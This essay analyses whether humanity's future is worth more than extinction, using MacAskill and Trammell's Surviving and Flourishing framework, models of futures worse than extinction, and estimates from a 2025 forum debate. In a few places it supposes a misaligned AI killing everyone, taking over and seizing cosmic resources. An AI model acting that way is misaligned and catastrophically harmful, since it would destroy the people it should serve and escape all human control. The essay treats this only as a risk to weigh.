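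The gamble scale extends below zero. For a future X that is worse than extinction, find the chance p of the best feasible future that would exactly make up for a chance 1 − p of X, so that the gamble is as good as extinction. Then:

v(X) = −p / (1 − p)

If someone would need even odds of the best feasible future, they value X at −1. If they would need a 90 percent chance, they value it at −9. If no odds short of certainty would be enough, X has no number on the scale because their view violates continuity.

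On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best achievable future is 1, futures worth 0.05 and −0.05 fall short of the best by nearly the same amount, but only the first is better than extinction. A near-best future must be better than extinction, but if we know only that the expected value is below the best, it could be 0.9, 0.05, −0.05 or −5.

The sign also depends on more than how the typical future turns out. As an invented example, suppose a surviving civilization has a 5 percent chance of a future worth 0.95, an 85 percent chance of one worth 0.02, and a 10 percent chance of one worth x. The expected value is:

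0.05 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.1x = 0.0645 + 0.1x

| Value of the bad future (x) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0645 |
| −0.3 | 0.0345 |
| −0.645 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.0355 |
| −10 | −0.9355 |

In every row, nine futures in ten are better than extinction, but the average turns negative once x falls below −0.645. If the bad future is worth −10, a chance of about 0.65 percent is enough to cancel the value of all the good futures, even if the rest of its original 10 percent chance goes to futures worth nothing. An estimate of 5–10 percent for Flourishing is therefore very sensitive to rare, terrible outcomes, which are also the ones we know least about.

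### Putting harm into the product model

Moorhouse and MacAskill's model multiplies scores between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a future worse than extinction. Some critics consider this a major mistake, because a civilization could spread suffering animals across the galaxies or create digital minds and treat them terribly.

Letting each score run from −1 to 1 would allow the model to represent futures worse than extinction, but multiplying two negative scores would give a positive value. A civilization that scored −0.8 on its treatment of digital minds, −0.8 on its treatment of animals and 1 on everything else would get 0.64, the same value as the best feasible future in the original five-factor model. If a third score were also −0.8, the value would be about −0.5. If each of five independent scores is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all futures have positive value,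 and 15 in 16 of those have two or four negative scores.

A better repair counts harm separately and subtracts it:

V = R × (G − wB)

R is the share of available resources the civilization uses. G is the good it gets from each unit, as a fraction of the maximum possible. B is the harm per unit, as a fraction of that same maximum, and w is how much more harm counts than an equal amount of good. G can still be a product of several scores, because a good life may need several things at once. One atrocity can no longer cancel another, and a civilization that uses twice the resources does twice as much good and harm.

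To stay close to the original, let R be one of the five scores and G the product of the other four, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose also that every civilization does a small amount of harm, with B at 0.01:

| Weight on harm (w) | Expected value (1 = perfection) | Share of futures worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 60% |
| 10 | −0.019 | 80% |

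The average turns negative when w passes 6.25, which is within MacAskill's range of 4–10. In the middle row, the reverse of the earlier example, most futures are worse than extinction, but a few very good ones make the average positive.

The 0.01 is invented, and with a tenth as much harm, the average would stay positive for any weight below 62.5. But the model does show why the average can turn negative more easily when the level of good is low. Each further score that G depends on halves G's average, so with five scores instead of four, the overall average turns negative when w passes about 3.1. Someone who thinks that a valuable life requires many things to go right, while agony requires only pain, has more reason to worry about a negative average than someone who thinks happiness is just as simple as agony.

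### Deliberate good and accidental harm

In *What We Owe the Future*, which he discussed with 80,000 Hours (2022), MacAskill argues that the worst possible future is much further below extinction than the best one is above it. But he thinks the best futures are more likely, since people often make things because they are good and hardly anyone makes things because they are bad, so he is still optimistic on balance.

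Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already worked out a similar argument in detail in their 2018 article *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They compare what future people or machines will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection. These values could be parallel (they agree), orthogonal (the future's rulers care about things that don't matter to us), or anti-parallel (the rulers value exactly what we disvalue). Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that reflection would tend to bring values closer to ours, and that values which drifted away would probably end up unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them, because there are vastly more ways to be different than to be opposite. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, isn't opposed to people flourishing.

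They argue that good futures would contain more value than bad ones contain disvalue, because people in good futures would produce value on purpose, while most of the harm in bad ones would be a side effect. As with Shulman's hedonium, deliberate production could be far more efficient than ordinary life, in which only about 20 percent of the energy a human body uses goes to the brain. They don't claim, however, that most futures will be good.

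Suppose a future full of minds designed for happiness is worth 1,000 units, and a future with incidental misery is worth −1. A 1 percent chance of the happy future then outweighs a 99 percent chance of the miserable one. But minds designed for misery might produce it just as efficiently, so that a future full of them is worth −1,000, and someone might create them out of sadism or to carry out a threat. With those numbers, whether the expected value is positive or negative depends almost entirely on whether deliberate happiness is more likely than deliberate misery.

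Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect goodwill toward others to be much more common than malice. As evidence, they note that many laws forbid hurting others and hardly any forbid helping them. They also think people cause most of today's suffering through indifference or laziness rather than malice, though they admit this is hard to quantify. Their view seems right about most people but less reassuring about the kind of person who seizes absolute power.

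Indifference can also do great damage. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, not because anyone set out to hurt chickens. Factory farming also grew while many societies were becoming kinder to people, so moral progress in one area is weak evidence about another. People may find it even harder to sympathize with digital workers than with chickens.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could outweigh intended benefits, and that nobody knows whether digital workers would be happy or miserable by default. They hope that even a little concern for these workers would prevent most of the suffering, since designers could probably remove it and keep most of the productivity. That is plausible, but it requires somebody to notice the suffering and be able to influence the design.

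Present-day numbers can't settle the matter either. There are three or four farmed land animals for every person, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which today's mix of people and animals spreads into space, with fewer animals per person. Total welfare in the model is positive if each creature's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Using the square root gives small animals far more weight. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a hundredth as much as a person instead of a ten-thousandth. Changing other uncertain inputs, such as how likely people are to improve wild animals' lives, could also flip the sign.

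### What might replace us

Even someone who expects humanity to make the universe worse might want it to survive, because whoever settled space instead could do more harm. Suppose human settlement is worth −1. If humanity died out, others would settle the same space with probability p, and the result would be x times as bad. Extinction would then have an expected value of −px, so survival is better only if px is greater than 1.

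If p is 50 percent, the figure MacAskill and Trammell suggest for aliens, the aliens' settlement would have to be more than twice as bad as ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilizations to be worse by our standards, since our values probably depend partly on human culture and human brains. But aliens might arrive billions of years later and reach fewer galaxies, which would reduce the harm they could do. We would need a lot of confidence about beings we have never met to say that they would do twice as much harm.

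The condition is easier to meet if a misaligned AI kills everyone, because the AI would probably then settle space, making p close to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement guided by human values would be better on nearly all moral views, so even pessimists should want to prevent such a takeover. Some pessimists would disagree, because an AI that cares only about paperclips might create far fewer minds that can suffer than a civilization that values life.

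Humanity might also relieve existing suffering, for example among wild animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this gives pessimists a further reason to favour survival. Whether it makes survival better than extinction depends on whether settlers would relieve more suffering than they created, and people who set out to spread life might well create more than they relieved.

### Leaving the choice to our descendants

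People who are unsure whether the future would be better or worse than extinction sometimes argue for surviving now and letting wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. If settlement would be bad, they could stay at home, whereas extinction can't be undone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this benefit "option value" and think it is fairly small. Descendants who would stay at home for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while indifferent or cruel ones would settle it even if the results would be bad.

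They illustrate this with made-up values for settling space:

| Moral view we would reach after reflection | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones | −100 | −10 |
| Both matter | −5 | 100 |

They treat the two views as equally likely, and the two kinds of actor as equally likely, so the average is −3.75. If good actors stay at home whenever settlement would be bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The future is still worse than extinction on average, because the column with most of the harm is unchanged.

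### Which disagreements are moral

Two people could accept every factual assumption in the repaired product model and still disagree about whether the future's value is positive or negative, because one sets w, the weight on suffering, at 1 and the other sets it at 10. No forecast could settle that disagreement, because it is about how much suffering matters.

Some people go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. They can point to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a world with any number of people in constant agony would be better than any population of wonderful lives without suffering, as long as it also contained enough lives barely worth living. Many people who can tolerate the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion find this one much harder to accept.

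The view that happiness can never make up for agony also has a drawback, since it implies that a single tortured person would make a universe full of happy people worse than an empty one. On this view, almost any large future is worse than extinction, and evidence that people will be kind makes little difference unless we can expect them to prevent extreme suffering completely. Views that give suffering a high but finite weight avoid this result, but they still imply that enough barely good lives could make up for the agony.

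Other disagreements are empirical, such as how often people will cause harm deliberately, what life will be like for digital workers, whether cruel societies will expand as fast as kind ones, and who would settle space in our absence. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can be a pessimist on these grounds alone. In the repaired model, raising B from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the average negative even when w is 1.

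A few questions are both empirical and moral. One is whether to weight animals by their neuron counts or by the square roots of those counts. Choosing involves an empirical guess about how much an insect can feel, which nobody knows how to determine, and a moral guess about whether a trillion faint discomforts matter more than one person's agony.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space looks positive on a majority, though not an overwhelming majority, of views that care about welfare, and negative only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things. Later writers have been less confident. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied with reasons why reducing extinction risk could be negative in expectation. In *Discussion Thread*, an Effective Altruism Forum debate, one participant thought the value of the future given survival was positive, "but not robustly so".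 Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we seem to be significantly or even completely ignorant of the future's net value.

Ignorance about the future's value doesn't by itself make the expected value zero. If someone's estimates range widely but are centred a little above zero, the expected value is still positive, though shaky. But someone who can't justify any estimate has no expected value to work with, so they can't use arguments about the future's value to determine whether preventing extinction is good or bad.

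### When raising the chance of survival does harm

Making survival more likely is good only if the futures in which we survive are better than extinction on average, but improving those futures is good either way. Suppose Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is −5 percent, so that their product, expected value, is −4 percent of the best feasible value. Raising Surviving to 90 percent lowers expected value to −4.5 percent, while raising Flourishing to −3 percent instead improves it to −2.4 percent.

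Forethought assumes in its supplement that Flourishing is positive, but notes in a footnote that preventing a catastrophe could still be bad, because the worlds that need saving may also be the ones most at risk of astronomical suffering. Suppose, in the earlier example, that Flourishing is 25 percent in the well-run world and −5 percent in the badly run one. The two worlds are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent in the first and 38 percent in the second, as before. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, so expected Flourishing is −3.5 percent. Removing all the risk would lower the overall expected value from 10.7 to 10 percent, even though average Flourishing across the two worlds is positive.

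Real projects rarely change only the chance of extinction. Preparing for pandemics or preventing nuclear war would also avert disasters that humanity would survive, perhaps with worse values and less cooperation afterwards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that averting such disasters has half the long-term benefit of avoiding extinction. They think even someone with the most sceptical combination of views should find targeted work on extinction risk somewhat unexciting or neutral rather than harmful. That seems optimistic if the person is confident that Flourishing is well below zero and the project mainly makes extinction less likely.

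There are also reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on whether Flourishing is positive or negative. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths among the people alive when the paper was written. MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, discusses theories on which the existence of humanity has value beyond the welfare of future lives. And believing that Flourishing is negative wouldn't justify trying to bring extinction about. That would mean killing billions of people based on a very uncertain estimate, when someone with that belief could work on making the future better instead.

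Some changes that would normally improve the future could make it worse. Helping a civilization reach more galaxies raises R in the repaired model, which multiplies both the good and the harm. If G − wB is negative, that expansion makes the future worse, and so does making the civilization richer or more stable, unless that also makes it kinder.

Preventing the worst outcomes doesn't have this problem. MacAskill counts risks of astronomical suffering under Flourishing, although his series concentrates on making good futures better. In the example with three possible futures, if x is −1, the expected value is −0.0355. Cutting the chance of the bad future from 10 to 5 percent, with a future of zero value in its place, would raise the expected value to 0.0145, so making survival more likely would do good instead of harm.

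## The published estimates and what they rest on

The estimate that a surviving civilization would achieve 5–10 percent of what it could is the judgment of one philosopher, MacAskill, whose figure has risen at least fivefold since 2022. Nobody has measured Flourishing or will be able to check a forecast of it for a very long time.

### How the 5–10 percent figure came about

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised his estimate to close to 10 percent after he came across some of the arguments about moral agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly to 5–10 percent after analysing them in more depth.

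Part of the increase could come from a different baseline. The 2025 essays compare the future with the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The 2022 phrase "what it might be" is vaguer and could mean something much better. If MacAskill was imagining a best future twice as good in 2022, the same outlook would have scored half as high then. But Forethought presents the revision as a change of mind, and the different baseline probably doesn't explain most of it.

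MacAskill and Trammell, who both know the arguments very well, give a much wider range in Forethought's supplement. They consider it reasonable to put Flourishing, the number that matters most here, anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, a fiftyfold range, and Surviving from 65 to 99 percent.

The choice of moral view probably affects the estimate more than anything else. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill considered what follows if value has an upper limit. He thought that people who believe in such a limit do so because of common-sense intuitions, and that the limit would then be very low by cosmic standards. A common-sense utopia in our solar system would be more than halfway to it, whereas on a linear view the same society might achieve 10⁻²² of the possible value.

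Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Flourishing is 60 percent on a bounded view and 1 percent on a linear one. Someone who averaged the two, weighting each by its chance of being right, would get about 5 percent if they gave the bounded view a 7 percent chance and about 10 percent if they gave it a 15 percent chance. A modest change in moral opinion could therefore double the estimate, though averaging across moral theories is itself disputed.

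MacAskill leaves the moral question open. In the symposium, he said it seemed problematic to give up a common-sense utopia for a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90 percent chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is better because its expected value is twice as high. He added that views on which extra value counts for less are also "really problematic", and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

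For someone who holds a linear view, the estimate depends mostly on trade. In the earlier example with 1,000 randomly chosen rulers, ideal trade raised the expected value from 0.1 to 57 percent. Nobody knows where between those figures a real negotiation over the galaxies would fall.

### Numbers that measure something else

*Beyond Existential Risk*, the 2026 paper by MacAskill and Assadi, argues about the shape of the distribution and gives no figure for Flourishing in its main text. It does contain a formula for dividing up the benefit of an action. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b stands for doing nothing useful and x for taking the action:

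change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if civilization survives. Suppose an action raises P from 80 to 81 percent and K from 10 to 11 percent. The first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0081, so almost 90 percent of the benefit comes from improving the future.

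MacAskill and Assadi propose in *Beyond Existential Risk* that people who want to improve the long-run future should work on any event where the decisions around it change that future's expected value by at least one part in a thousand. If Flourishing is 10 percent, raising it to 10.01 percent would be enough. A change that small would be hard to detect when Flourishing itself might be 1 percent or 50 percent.

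A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested a simpler way to think about the total. They were pessimistic about getting far above zero unless humanity has some comprehensive process for deciding what to do with its future. If it does, the value achieved would depend mainly on the share of resources people used as the process recommended. The commenter gave no numbers, but a 30 percent chance of having such a process and a 25 percent share of resources, for example, would give 7.5 percent, which is within MacAskill's range. This method requires no estimates about moral theories, but its two inputs are just as hard to know.

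The symposium also produced several estimates of the chance of extinction, which bear on Surviving and can't be compared with estimates of Flourishing. MacAskill put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life passes a point of no return this century at 1–5 percent. Moorhouse put the chance of its extinction this century well below 1 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere at about 90 percent without a well-enforced global moratorium.

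These writers disagree about the facts and also count different things. Moorhouse counts surviving AI systems as intelligent life, and he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left none. Colbourn thought AI successors probably wouldn't be alive or matter morally. MacAskill was at least 80 percent confident that there would be many conscious AI systems if AI took over. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed to another disagreement, over whether another species would develop a technological culture like ours if a pandemic killed everyone. He thought it very unlikely, whereas MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not.

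Some estimates compare two kinds of future without measuring how good either would be. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding reports that the writer Brian Tomasik gives a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI. Someone could agree with Tomasik and still put Flourishing at 50 percent, 1 percent or below zero.

On discussion forums, people sometimes give probabilities for named outcomes, from strong utopia down to strong dystopia. Calculating Flourishing from these also requires a value for each outcome. Suppose someone expects a 50 percent chance of a weak utopia, a 40 percent chance of a pretty good future and a 10 percent chance of something worthless. Flourishing is 49 percent if the first two are worth 0.9 and 0.1, but only 10 percent if they are worth 0.2 and 0.001. These forecasts can also be partly true by definition.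 If "aligned AI" means that people have solved every problem in aiming AI at what they would ideally want, we learn very little from a high chance of utopia given aligned AI.

### What voters in the 2025 debate were voting on

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held on 17–23 March 2025. Users debated whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. They placed themselves on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*).

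A position on that line isn't an estimate of Flourishing. One voter whose comment appears in *Discussion Thread* thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Others rejected work to prevent extinction because they expected the future to contain too much suffering. Two voters could therefore both put Flourishing at 10 percent and vote at opposite ends, or vote the same way while disagreeing about whether the future is worth having.

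Voters also interpreted "extinction" differently. The organizers counted AI that outlived humanity as survival, but one voter reported ignoring this definition because it changed the question's ordinary meaning. Under the official definition, much AI safety work counts as making futures better rather than preventing extinction, so a supporter of that work might agree or disagree depending on which definition they used.

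### From the estimates to a ratio

The earlier ratio of 36, for Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, is one case of a general formula:

ratio = S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S))

The figure of 36 is the odds of Surviving divided by the odds for Flourishing. Surviving at 80 percent gives odds of 4 to 1, Flourishing at 10 percent gives odds of 1 to 9, and 4 divided by one ninth is 36. MacAskill notes in *Introducing Better Futures* that raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

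| Surviving | Flourishing 1% | Flourishing 5% | Flourishing 10% | Flourishing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 99 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 65% | 184 | 35 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 396 | 76 | 36 | 4 |
| 95% | 1,881 | 361 | 171 | 19 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 1,881 | 891 | 99 |

MacAskill and Trammell's estimates of the ratio range from 1.9 to 9,801. Their own views lean towards the higher end, and allowing for uncertainty, they settle on roughly 100. The last row of their printed table has misplaced decimals. For a 1 percent reduction in each problem, it gives gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are the gains from solving each problem completely. The correct gains are 0.000001 and 0.009801, and their ratio is still 9,801.

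The table also shows that a high risk of catastrophe lowers the ratio. If Surviving is 10 percent, which is roughly what Colbourn's estimate implies, and Flourishing is also 10 percent, the two problems are equally large. If Flourishing is 50 percent, the problem of survival is nine times as large. Colbourn added that if extinction is both likely and near, work on improving the future won't have time to have an effect.

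The ratio of 100 also looks high for someone who is seriously unsure which estimates are right. MacAskill and Trammell's three examples pair Surviving of 65, 95 and 99 percent with Flourishing of 50, 5 and 1 percent. If all three are equally likely to be right, solving the survival problem would add about 6 percentage points of value on average and solving the flourishing problem about 74, a ratio of about 12. Almost all the expected benefit of ensuring survival comes from the first example, where survival is least likely and Flourishing is highest. Even if that example has only a 10 percent chance of being right and the other two are equally likely, the ratio is about 47.

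The ratio also depends on what counts as survival, even if expectations about the future stay the same. Suppose the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the best feasible value. If Surviving is 80 percent, Flourishing is 10 percent and the ratio is 36. If only total extinction counts as failing to survive, Surviving might be 97 percent, since a 3 percent risk is in the middle of MacAskill's range for extinction. Some near-worthless futures would then count as survival, which would lower Flourishing to about 8.2 percent and raise the ratio to about 360.

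If scale is measured by equal absolute changes, the original figures make one percentage point of Flourishing worth 8 times as much as one percentage point of Surviving. The factor of 36 comes from comparing equal proportional reductions in each problem, a reasonable convention that MacAskill and Trammell prefer.

The existence of aliens could shift the ratio in the other direction. Maxime Riché, who took part in the symposium, argued that other civilizations would claim most of the resources we left unused and might use them about as well as we would. He thought this could reduce the value of preventing extinction by 75–90 percent. MacAskill found the argument promising, though he expected the reduction to be at most tenfold. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI could take the resources before aliens reached them.

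### If the world needed saving

The ratio also assumes that preventing a catastrophe gives us an average future. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this, because a world that comes close to catastrophe is probably in poor shape in other ways.

In their earlier example of well-run and badly run worlds, 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run ones. Someone who has just prevented a catastrophe should therefore expect Flourishing of 1.9 percent instead of the average of 10 percent.

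Removing every risk of catastrophe is then worth only about a fifth of what it seemed to be. Across all the worlds in the example, it would add 0.38 percentage points of value, while perfect flourishing would add about 70, so the ratio of the second gain to the first rises from 36 to about 185.

The effect reverses if the more dangerous worlds are also the more promising ones. If the two levels of Flourishing are swapped, so that the riskier worlds have 19 percent and the safer ones 1 percent, the expected Flourishing of a rescued world is 18.1 percent and the ratio falls to about 20. One reason this could happen, according to MacAskill and Trammell, is that we don't know how much capability AI could get from a given amount of computation. If it could get a great deal, AI may advance faster and be more likely to take over, but the same computation could also produce more value if people stayed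 in control. They find this argument less convincing than the one about badly run worlds.

Their view seems more plausible if the danger comes from incompetence or conflict than if it is mostly technical, because a thoughtful society could also find AI very hard to align. A rescued world might also face further catastrophes, since whatever made the first one likely may still be there.

### The tractability objection

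A large problem can still be a poor use of effort if nobody can do much about it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10–100 times as neglected as Surviving but that progress on it is 10–100 times as hard, and they say these two factors roughly cancel.

With a scale ratio of 100, their guesses would make extra work on Flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on Surviving. Yet they conclude only that the two are at least comparable in value, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that Flourishing has higher priority. That caution seems right, because if the ratio is 12, as in the calculation with three equally likely cases, the least favourable of their other guesses would make extra work on Flourishing only 1.2 times as valuable.

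Progress on better rules for AI rights or distant galaxies will probably be slow, because such rules need legislation, often in many countries, and some people would lose money or power under them. A single company or foundation, by contrast, can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should become permanent.

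Today's research on questions about other star systems could also become irrelevant, because those questions may arise only after AI has become far better than we are at working on them. MacAskill and Trammell think the research can be worth doing even if this cuts its value by 90 percent. They acknowledge that a new field takes years to become useful, so the work looks better if highly capable AI is at least three years away.

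The case that Flourishing is neglected rests partly on how much people would pay to survive. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. For a population of about 330 million, reducing the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth about $3.3 trillion, though MacAskill and Trammell say only that it is over $1 trillion. By contrast, hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant galaxies are put to their best use.

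Tremlett and another participant in the symposium doubted that the government's figure could support this argument. Officials use it to choose between much smaller safety measures, and actual spending per life varies greatly. This objection affects the trillion-dollar figure more than the basic comparison, since most people plainly care more about staying alive than about other galaxies. But this preference also counts against tractability, because it is easier to warn people about a danger they already fear than to persuade them to care about something new.

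MacAskill and Trammell also give a mathematical reason to expect some progress. Suppose each doubling of resources solves about 10 percent of an ordinary problem. On a problem ten times as hard, each doubling solves 1 percent, so solving 10 percent takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. On a problem ten times as easy, a single doubling would solve nearly all of it. They infer that problems which seem at all tractable usually fall within about a hundredfold range of difficulty. The inference is fair for problems where effort reliably helps, but it doesn't cover those where people can't tell whether they are making things better or worse.

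They put more weight on the history of AI safety. A decade ago, someone worried about AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Now there are dozens of organizations. This growth shows that people found work to do, but not that they reduced the risk. The example also leaves out any fields that failed to grow.

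Mogensen worried that better values or institutions might wear away unless something locks them in, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. Their disagreement matters a great deal for how tractable it is to improve the future, because most improvements would last for only a tiny part of it without lock-in.

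The choice between the two kinds of work may matter less in practice than the ratio implies. When someone in the symposium asked what people would do differently, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of examples. More caution and wisdom in developing advanced AI would make both extinction and a poor future less likely. He thought prioritizing flourishing would most benefit research on digital minds, while prioritizing survival would most benefit work on methods of controlling AI.

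### Whether such forecasts are possible

One voter in the debate week wrote, "I genuinely have no idea", and another called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. Estimating Flourishing requires a forecast of what people and AI systems will want after enormous changes, a moral theory for scoring the results, and a percentile for the best feasible future. Forecasters usually improve by learning when they were wrong, but nobody will learn how accurate these estimates were in time to improve them.

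MacAskill's estimate rose at least fivefold in three years because of arguments, which suggests how uncertain the estimates are. A few more years of argument could move his as far again, in either direction. Most of the estimates come from people who work together or read each other's drafts, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

Comparing the two problems takes less knowledge than estimating either one. As long as Flourishing is positive, the ratio is above 1 whenever Surviving is higher than Flourishing. Someone who is confident that Surviving is above 50 percent can therefore conclude that Flourishing is the larger problem, even if they can't say whether it is 1 percent or 40 percent. But they would have to narrow that range to estimate how much of the possible value a surviving civilization would achieve.
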